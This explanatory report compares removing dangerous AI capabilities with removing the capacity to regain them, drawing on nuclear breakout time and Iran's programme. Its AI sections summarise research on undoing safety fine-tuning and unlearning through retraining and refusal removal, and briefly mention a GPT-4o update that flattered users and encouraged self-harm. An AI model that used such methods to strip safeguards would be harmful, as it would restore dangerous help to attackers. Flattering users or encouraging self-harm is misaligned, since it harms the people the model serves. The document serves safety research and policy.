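# Removing dangerous AI capabilities versus removing the capacity to regain them

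## What is the difference between removing a capability and removing the capacity to regain it?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can help people with dangerous work, from breaking into computer networks to developing biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help novices with such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers and governments can also alter a model so that it no longer shows the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge out of its training material, delete the model, or stop building such models for a time. All of these measures aim to remove a capability, meaning something that a model, or the organisation that runs it, can do now and that a test can show. Latent capacity is whatever remains afterwards that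 would let someone regain the capability. A model, a company or a state can lose a capability and keep most of the latent capacity behind it.

Two hypothetical language models, A and B, once scored 70% on a test of dangerous knowledge with four options per question. Their developers then tried to remove that knowledge, and both models now score 25%, the score expected from guessing. When each is trained again on material from the forbidden subject, Model A returns to 70% after 100 training steps (small adjustments to the numbers inside the model), while Model B needs 10,000. Before the retraining, a regulator who saw only the test scores would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

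The difference between removing a capability and removing the capacity to regain it is how much data, computing, money or time, or how many training steps, someone needs to bring the capability back to a stated level. Nuclear experts have long made a similar estimate, called breakout time, for states without a bomb. The idea is newer for AI models, and estimates depend a good deal on the method used.

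### How a model gains and loses a capability

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples to predict text. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections, and they hold everything the model has learned. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights each time it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People in the field call the chips and processing "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in equivalents of a standard chip, Nvidia's H100.

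Fine-tuning is further training of the finished network on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it good at reading medical scans. It can be very cheap compared with pretraining. Bengio and colleagues mention a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one large Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, on the output of a stronger one. Safety fine-tuning uses the same procedure to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it comes late in the model's training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Pretraining data filtering intervenes earlier, by leaving chosen material out of the text the model first learns from.

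Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills. Researchers usually compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), measures success by how closely the two models' outputs match. It groups methods by whether they aim to eliminate the knowledge inside the model or only to restrict its outputs, accepting that the knowledge may remain.

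The definition has a gap because it compares only outputs. Ren and colleagues count methods as unlearning even if they leave the weights unchanged and only add an instruction or some examples to each user's request. Such a method could match the retrained model's answers very well, but anyone who removed the added text would recover the original model without any training.

### Measuring recovery cost

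Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give recovery cost an exact form, which they call a loss hitting time. The loss is a number that grows with the model's errors on a task. The hitting time is the smallest number of updates after which the loss on the target task has fallen to a set threshold, for a stated way of training:

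τ(θ; P) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θ is the weights as the developer released them, and θₜ is the weights after t updates. L is the average loss on the target task, and ε is the threshold. P is the training protocol, which specifies which weights may change, the update rule, the step size, and how examples are sampled. E averages over repeated runs because the sampling is partly random. If the loss never falls to ε, the hitting time is infinite. With ε set at the loss corresponding to a score of 70%, the hitting time is 100 updates for model A and 10,000 for model B.

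The number of training steps needed to recover a capability depends on the protocol P that someone uses, as well as on the model. Rosati and colleagues account for this by also defining a robust version of the measure, which uses the fastest protocol in a family. A single experiment can therefore overstate how safe a model is but cannot understate it, because if one team needed 10,000 steps, another team with a better protocol may need fewer. The count leaves out any preparation before the first update, which has to be measured separately. Steps can also differ in how much data they use. A hundred steps that each use a thousand passages of text consume more data than a thousand steps that each use ten.

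Whether someone can regain a removed capability can depend as much on the data they have as on the method. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some language models looked robust after unlearning when they were retrained only on material they were supposed to keep, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the retraining also included some of the forgotten data. A removed capability can also return under new fine-tuning when no one is trying to regain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this return, called relearning, from harmless data that has no overlap with the recovered content.

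Other researchers measure the same thing differently. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tracks the whole course of retraining, whereas a hitting time records only one crossing point. *UnAct* (2026) measures accuracy after a fixed number of retraining steps, using image classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture. After five steps, accuracy on that class was back to 87.3% for models treated with one unlearning method and 33.6% for models treated with another, compared with 0.0% for a model that had never seen the class.

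That last figure provides a baseline, which the example of A and B lacks. Removing a capability from a model can't make it impossible to learn, since even a model that never had it can be taught. The sensible standard for complete removal is that restoring the capability should be at least as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Model B meets this standard if such a model would need 10,000 steps to learn the capability, but if it would need a million, B still retains much of what helps a model relearn it.

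A model can stop showing a capability before it loses the capacity to regain it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a harmless capability in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small model on English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal handling of French broke down only after about a hundred steps. The researchers tested this internal handling by comparing the model's response to real sentences with its response to the same words shuffled. When they put French back into the training, a model from before the breakdown recovered the language at once, while a model from after it relearned French far less readily. Neither model was writing French when the retraining began, so a test of output alone would not have distinguished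 them.

Luo and colleagues also timed relearning in networks trained on an artificial grammar, where they could count exactly how often each rule appeared. They had fine-tuned the networks to stop using half of the rules. For a long while after the networks stopped using them, most levels of the grammar could be relearned much faster than an untrained network could learn them. After very long fine-tuning, that advantage had nearly gone, and some levels took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch because retraining first had to undo the suppression. The timings come from a single run on a toy problem, but they show that networks that have all stopped using the same rules can differ widely in how long they take to relearn them, from almost no time to somewhat longer than starting over.

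### Where latent capacity sits

So far the latent capacity has been inside one model. But a model is also a product, and those who made it once may be able to make it again. Casper and colleagues list talent, data, compute and infrastructure among the resources that go into a model. For the present question these fall into two groups, which together with the weights make three places where latent capacity can sit:

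- **The weights.** Knowledge may persist there after the model has stopped showing it, as French did.
- **Data and human know-how.** This covers the documents from which a model could learn the subject, the records of how the last model was built, and the engineers who remember what worked.
- **Chips and institutions.** Training needs data centres and power, and also a company or state agency with the money and organisation to run them.

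The common measures reach these places very unevenly.

| Measure | Weights | Data and know-how | Chips and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Changes how the model responds; may leave the knowledge in place | No effect | No effect |
| Machine unlearning | Aims at the knowledge, or at its expression | No effect | No effect |
| Pretraining data filtering | Keeps the knowledge from entering, as far as the filter works | Leaves the material out of one training run; the material still exists | No effect |
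| Weight deletion | Removes them, if every copy goes | No effect | No effect |
| Development pause | Existing models stay | Some may fade if teams break up | Stay, unless the pause also covers chips |

Four of the five measures act on particular models. They can make it harder, perhaps much harder, to recover a capability from those models, but they don't remove the means of building another model with the same capability. Weight deletion is the most thorough of the four, since anyone who wants the capability has to train a new model. The fifth measure, a pause, acts on the organisation's conduct, in that its people agree not to use a capacity they mostly still have.

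Deletion is also rarer than it looks, because companies often withdraw a model without destroying it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, which also repeats the company's commitment to preserve model weights. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the pledge as covering all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include research and the welfare of the models themselves. In the terms used here, though, a retired model has a recovery cost close to zero for the company that holds its weights.

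A US government order in June 2026 similarly led to customers losing access to a capability that the models themselves still had. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, the Free Press Journal reported. It restored customer access to Fable 5 nearly three weeks later, on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

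### Why open weights raise the stakes

Anthropic could switch those models off because they are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on machines it controls and users send requests to those machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control."

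Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

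For a closed model, the number of training steps needed to recover a capability is only one of several obstacles. An outsider who wants to retrain the model must first get the weights, unless the company lets customers fine-tune it through an online service, as some do. Researchers have used such services to undo safeguards, but the company can monitor customers and cut them off. It can also put filters around the model that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can discard the filters and try one training method after another with nobody watching. The robust hitting time that Rosati and colleagues define, which takes the fastest method in the family, is a better guide than their other hitting time to how many training steps such a person needs.

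Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They think tamper resistance can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", so for open weights the only question is how hard it is to recover a removed capability. The developer has to make recovery hard enough before release, because the released weights stay the same while training methods improve. Retraining them can become easier over time, and the developer can't make it harder again.

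The distinction between open-weight and closed models holds only as long as companies keep the weights of their closed models secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have the same access to the weights as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the stolen model would probably be stronger.

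## How do nuclear experts measure the capacity to rebuild, and can it be removed?

A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons quickly but has not done so. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil are common examples. A state can become latent without wanting weapons, because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Some states may stay latent to keep the option open, which specialists call hedging.

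Breakout time measures latency as the time from a state's decision to break a limit until it reaches a defined dangerous threshold. Some researchers have proposed adapting the measure for AI. Nuclear analysts usually set the threshold at enough fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) for the core of one bomb. Every country has a breakout time in this sense, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Breakout time is therefore broader than recovery cost, because it also applies to states that never had the capability. Iran has never built a nuclear weapon, and for years estimates of its breakout time described how soon it could produce bomb material for the first time. Since Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, the estimates have also described how soon it could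 recover what it lost.

### The arithmetic for Iran in 2015

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that sustains a nuclear explosion. A standard weapon needs about 90%. Iran raises the share with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, or SWU. Breakout time is roughly the work needed for one bomb divided by the work the machines can do in a year.

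Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, set out the figures in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* when the 2015 agreement was close. The IAEA calls the amount it counts as enough for one weapon a "significant quantity", and Heinonen took this as about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Other authors write 25 kg. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute defines the quantity as 25 kg of uranium-235 alone, which at 90% purity comes with nearly 3 kg of other uranium. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first model, the IR-1, and Heinonen assumed that each did 1 SWU of work a year:

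5,000 SWU ÷ (9,000 centrifuges × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 0.56 years, or between six and seven months

The result depends on how well the machines run. Heinonen put their past performance at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year each, and at the lower figure the same calculation gives almost nine months.

Iran could go faster because it did not have to start with natural uranium. It had 7.5 to 8 tonnes of uranium gas already enriched to 3.5%, and most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Reaching 3.5% means removing about 800 of the other atoms, which leaves seven in 200. Reaching 90% from there means removing fewer than 200 more. Using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, Henderson put the work for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at about 170 SWU from natural uranium and 63 SWU from uranium at 3.67%. That is a little over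 a third as much work, which cuts six or seven months to about two and a half. Heinonen's own estimate with the existing stock was three months, and Henderson gives the estimate before the deal as two or three months.

The stock reduced the time Iran needed by about as much as doubling its machines would have. Heinonen calculated that if Iran had switched on another 9,000 idle centrifuges and used only natural uranium, it would also have needed about three months. Until an interim agreement in 2013, Iran also had about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%. Reaching that level takes about nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, and the Arms Control Association cites this stock as one reason estimates were so short at the time.

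### How the 2015 deal aimed at one year

In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years and to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years. Before the deal it had about 10,000 kg. Even if enriched further, 300 kg was far too little for a bomb, so to build one Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, with little more than half as many working centrifuges as before. Heinonen's calculation then becomes 5,000 divided by 5,060, which gives almost exactly a year.

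That left little margin, because even 300 kg of enriched uranium would save Iran some time. For an earlier proposal with 6,500 centrifuges, Heinonen had calculated that Iran would need nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight months if it kept 500 kg of enriched uranium. He wanted to know what assumptions the US government had used to reach its estimate of a year. Estimates can be longer if analysts allow time for Iran to rearrange its machines for higher enrichment, or expect breakages and wasted material.

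The US government wanted a breakout time of at least a year so that other countries would have time to notice a violation and stop it. Heinonen divided breakout time into detection time and action time, or the response window. If Iran broke the deal openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks and its board to need another week or two to respond. If Iran hid the violation, inspectors would have to rely on samples from its sites. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations would take at least one more. With breakout times like those he had calculated, that left three or four months to act, which he thought extremely short. With a breakout time of a full year, three months of detection would leave nine months to act.

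According to the Arms Control Association, which supported the agreement, the agreement's goal was to make breakout harder and less attractive. The negotiators did not try to make a bomb impossible. Iran kept its engineers, their knowledge of weapons, and most of its centrifuges, which were held in storage, so the longer breakout time lasted only as long as Iran kept to the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in May 2019. By June 2020, estimates of the breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six. By early 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, Iran could have made the material for a first bomb within days.

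### What the measure leaves out

A state with enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb must still turn the uranium gas into metal, make the core, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association reported in 2020 that, according to former US officials, these steps could take Iran about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from that summer estimated that Iran was six months away from having enough material and about two years away from having a bomb.

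A single bomb would also be of doubtful use. According to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a state with one crude device is in the most precarious position, because others have strong reason to attack before it can build more. Waiting until it could make several would take more uranium and time, and increase the risk of detection. Analysts also tend to assume that every machine works perfectly, which Henderson calls unlikely even without the foreign sabotage that has repeatedly hit Iran's programme.

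These simplifications all make a usable arsenal look closer than it is. Secret plants make it look further away, because the calculation includes only the machines and uranium that analysts know about. US intelligence judged that if Iran decided to build weapons, it would more likely use undeclared sites, a route that specialists call "sneak-out". Heinonen recalled that Russia's centrifuge programme went undetected for years, and that Syria's reactor and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant came as surprises.

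Breakout time measures a state's capability, not its intentions. Iran's fell by half or more between 2019 and 2020, yet the US State Department judged in 2020 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Iranian officials described the steps that shortened it as pressure for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association also warned that a short breakout time can become an argument for bombing. A short estimate encourages people to think that others must stop a state before it has the material for a bomb, even though the state would still need months to build the weapon.

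The Brookings commentary, which defended the draft deal, accepts much of this criticism but still calls breakout time useful because it is a number people can use to compare proposals. Some errors in the estimates don't change which proposal has the longer breakout time. If every centrifuge does a quarter less work than assumed, the estimates for 5,060 and 9,000 centrifuges both lengthen by a third, and breakout still takes longer with 5,060.

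Breakout time is a poor guide when proposals differ in something it doesn't measure, such as inspection. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued that Iran should have to destroy the roughly 14,000 spare centrifuges that the deal let it store, since it would surely use them in a breakout. The Brookings author replied that Iran had needed two years to install about 11,000 machines and that inspectors would notice any rush to install more. Without spares, Iran would also demand a factory to replace worn-out machines, and a legal factory would make secret production harder to spot. Kuperman's proposal could therefore have lengthened the calculated breakout time while also lengthening the time inspectors needed to detect cheating.

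### South Africa, Iraq and Libya

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. It began dismantling its six bombs around 1990 and, as Heinonen notes, had destroyed the programme before the IAEA saw it. It kept the highly enriched uranium, under IAEA safeguards, so it retained some of its capacity to rebuild. It has not tried to rebuild a bomb in the more than thirty years since, so its history is better evidence of a lasting political choice than evidence that rebuilding would be hard.

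Iraq was forced to give up its nuclear weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors removed its bomb-grade material and destroyed equipment and buildings, and years of sanctions and monitoring followed. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country on behalf of the US-led coalition after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and that its ability to rebuild had declined steadily from then on. Iraq still had scientists who had worked on the bomb, but they had spent more than a decade without the plants, materials or work needed to sustain the programme.

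Libya agreed to give up its programme in December 2003, and the United States and Britain shipped the key equipment out within months. Libya had bought much of it from a smuggling network and had put little of it to use. Removing the equipment therefore took away a larger share of its capacity than it would have in a country that could make its own centrifuges.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

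Iran makes its own centrifuges. It also had about 408 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, nearly enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, the attacks put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). By any ordinary test, Iran had lost most of its known capability to enrich uranium.

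Officials and experts disagreed immediately about how long Iran would need to rebuild. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The US Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated a setback of months, and a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission both said it would take years. They disagreed partly because they were timing different things. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Gabbard was talking about rebuilding three large sites, and Iran would not need all of them to get back within reach of a bomb. US and Israeli estimates had differed in a similar way before the strikes. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes this to US analysts timing a weapon that Iran could deliver and Israeli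 analysts timing a crude device.

How soon Iran could have material for a bomb depended more on whether it still had access to its enriched uranium than on the damage to its buildings. The CSIS analysis considered two cases, both assuming that Iran had thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere. If Iran could still reach all of its enriched uranium, it might have enough material for one bomb in one to three months. If the strikes had destroyed or buried the uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, it would need at least six to twelve months. These estimates were rough, since nobody outside Iran could inspect the situation.

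A second campaign began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US forces concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel also hit several nuclear sites. In May, three sources told Reuters that US intelligence had not changed its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a weapon. Before June 2025 the estimate was three to six months, and afterwards it was nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). By this estimate, destroying or badly damaging every enrichment plant known to be operating had set Iran back about six months, and two months of further war had caused no additional delay. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of the programme, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material,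 probably too deep underground for US bombs to reach.

| Who made the estimate | What they timed | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, before June 2025 | Building a weapon | 3–6 months | Arab News |
| Israel's Mossad, before June 2025 | A crude device | 15 days | CSIS |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Setback to the programme | Months | Arms Control Association |
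| Pentagon spokesman, mid-2025 | Setback to the programme | 1–2 years | Arms Control Association |
| Tulsi Gabbard, mid-2025 | Rebuilding the three bombed sites | Years | Arms Control Association |
| CSIS analysis, 2025 | Material for one bomb | 1–3 months if Iran can reach its stock; at least 6–12 if not | CSIS |
| US intelligence, after June 2025 and again in May 2026 | Building a weapon | 9–12 months | Arab News |

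The US government disputes that the campaigns achieved little. A White House spokeswoman said that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities and that the 2026 war had decimated the defence industry that once shielded them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials have argued that Iran would now find it harder to protect its sites from attack if it rushed for a bomb. Outside government, the Institute for Science and International Security also concluded in May 2026 that Iran had suffered a major setback, citing damaged facilities and the deaths of key personnel (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*).

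Other specialists stress what remains of Iran's nuclear programme. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the New York Times that "the capability is largely still there" (quoted in Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, listed about 450 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, surviving centrifuges and technical expertise. He said that destroying any single component would not end the programme (Ynet, *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear*, 2026).

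By November 2026 the estimates relied on old information. Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA could not verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which it estimated at 440.9 kg and would normally check every month. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared just before the war, or whether the plant held any nuclear material. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks. It says its programme is peaceful. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

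The loss of inspections complicates any claim that the strikes gave other countries more time to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. Before June 2025, Iran needed only days to make material for a bomb, but inspectors visited its enrichment plants regularly and would have noticed a change. Afterwards it probably needed months, but the inspections had stopped. In the worst case that the Arms Control Association considered in July 2025, Iran had already moved uranium and advanced centrifuges to a small secret site and could make the material within weeks. If detection takes long enough, other countries can have less time to respond even when Iran needs longer to make the material.

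Outsiders can partly observe the recovery of Iran's missile industry. In April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that strikes had razed Iran's missile factories and that it could no longer build missiles. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) reports that in November a Western official put production at up to 50 missiles a month, about half the prewar rate. The biggest plants were still out of action, but Iran was using parts it had stockpiled before the war and others it could still buy abroad.

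### Can know-how fade?

Many nuclear specialists think knowledge is the one part of a nuclear programme that nobody can remove. In 2020 the Arms Control Association wrote that limits on Iran could lengthen the time to a bomb but "cannot undo that knowledge", and it made a similar point after the strikes. On this view, outsiders can take away only a state's materials and machines, and a state that has learned to make a nuclear weapon can always make one again.

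The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge consists of facts and instructions that people can write down and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. People acquire it by practice and by working beside someone who has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and the recollections of weapon designers, and concluded that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge as well as physics.

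According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, thought at first that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

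MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designing stops and the last designers retire without training successors, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". A later generation would have the textbooks and perhaps the drawings, but would have to reinvent part of the work. Their argument is compatible with a determined state building the bomb again, which is all the opposing view strictly requires. The disagreement is over how much time and effort a long interruption would add to rebuilding. That is hard to measure because states that stop designing nuclear weapons seldom start again in public.

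Iraq's decline after 1991 fits the argument, but Iraq also lost its equipment and materials, so nobody can tell how much of the decline came from fading skill. Iran is a harder case. US intelligence and the IAEA believe that Iran halted its effort to develop a warhead in 2003, yet more than twenty years later US intelligence thought Iran could build a weapon within months. Such skills may last, or analysts may not adjust their estimates much for lack of practice. Iran may also never have stopped practising. Israel and some experts contend that it secretly continued important parts of the effort, and the CSIS analysis cites reports of new computer modelling and experiments by 2024.

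Killing scientists is a deliberate attempt to destroy know-how. David Albright, a former UN inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the deaths had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. If he is right, some of the damage would make a weapon less reliable without delaying it, and breakout time would not measure that damage.

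Building nuclear weapons takes organisation as well as skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis writes that a state's requirements include institutions that can manage a large construction project, as well as physicists, materials and money. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons mean. He argues that to make disarmament as irreversible as possible, a state has to take the whole system apart and let its tacit knowledge erode. South Africa, by contrast, destroyed its bombs but kept its nuclear material.

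### A world ready to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that the world might be more dangerous than it is now if every nuclear-armed state gave up its weapons but kept its latency. He pictured perhaps a dozen countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice (reprinted in First Things, 2009). Each would hold practice drills and would have already chosen targets among the others' nuclear facilities. A few bombs could be decisive against an opponent with none, though they matter little against one with hundreds, so whoever rebuilt first could coerce or attack the rest. Each state would therefore have a reason to move first in any crisis.

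His argument assumes that breakout times are short. If every former nuclear power needed five years to rebuild, none could win a race to rearm within a single crisis, and the others would have time to respond once they noticed one rebuilding. So it is mainly an argument against removing the weapons while leaving the capacity to rebuild them almost untouched. Differences between states would also matter, because the state that could rebuild fastest would have the most leverage.

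Others have thought the same readiness could keep the peace. Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that disarmed states could deter one another through their ability to rearm, because a state that cheated would know its victims could soon rearm too. Michael O'Hanlon, in a 2012 Brookings paper, accepted the goal of abolition but wanted any treaty to set clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation.

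Latency may already give some states influence without weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that a state able to build a bomb quickly can deter opponents because it might arm if they threaten it, but that latency can also provoke the attacks it is supposed to prevent. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe found that states that use their nuclear programmes to bargain do best with moderate latency. They are close enough to the bomb to make a convincing threat to build one, but not so close that nobody believes their promise to stop.

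Iran was very close to a nuclear weapon in June 2025, but its latency did not protect it from an Israeli attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the strikes by saying that Iran could produce nuclear weapons in a very short time, perhaps within months. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch in Israeli military intelligence, denies that a bomb was imminent and thinks the strikes did not fundamentally change Iran's motivation. He said that Iran's leaders now see nuclear weapons as the ultimate protection against another attack. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, said that the dominant voices in Iran call these weapons a necessity, but she was not certain that its leaders would decide to build them.

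## Does safety fine-tuning remove a dangerous capability?

After safety fine-tuning, a language model refuses to help with dangerous work, but its weights still hold most or all of the knowledge it would need to help. In this way it is like a state with nuclear latency, which has no nuclear weapons but has the means to build them.

A model gains its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and programming in pretraining. In safety fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. To do well, the model has to recognise such requests and respond to them differently. It doesn't have to forget any chemistry or programming, and forgetting would make it worse at harmless tasks that its developers also care about.

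*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b performed on four biology tests. Most of the questions were not openly harmful, and the model refused in large numbers on only one test. It scored zero on that test, but the score measured only refusal. After the researchers retrained the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology, it outscored human experts on the same test. Some of the gain came from the extra biology training, so the model did not have all of the knowledge from the start.

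*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* separates refusal from knowledge more clearly by removing the refusals from Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The models became far more willing to answer dangerous biology questions, and the larger ones scored as well as before or better on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Scores also rose with model size, so refusals were blocking access to more of this knowledge in the larger models.

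Whether safety fine-tuning seems to remove a capability therefore depends on the test. A model that refuses openly harmful requests would seem to have lost the capability, even if its answers to neutral questions about the same subject would show that it was still there.

### Why a little retraining can undo refusals

The model learned to refuse late in training, from far fewer examples than it saw in pretraining. Someone can retrain it to comply without teaching it anything new about biology or computers.

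The retraining need not have a harmful purpose. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records, which contain many helpful answers and hardly any refusals. This probably weakens the safeguards because the training rewards answering and does nothing to maintain refusals.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Qi and co-authors showed that fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of two leading models, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but less.

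Later safeguards have not lasted much longer. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone the best safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Papers that propose sturdier safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams tested such safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps. A model is unlikely to learn a scientific field in so few steps, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data resisted up to 10,000 steps.

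Requiring thousands of fine-tuning steps rather than hundreds may add little cost. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be much of an obstacle.

### What TamperBench found

Safeguards used to be hard to compare because each team tested its own with different methods and scores. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights through the same tests. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against tampering. The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal signals while it was running. For each model and method, the team tried dozens of variations and reported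 the most damaging.

A variation counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rule excluded models that had stopped refusing but become useless. Without it, the most damaging variation for one model would have been one that cut its score from 59% to 18%, and few people could do much harm with such a model.

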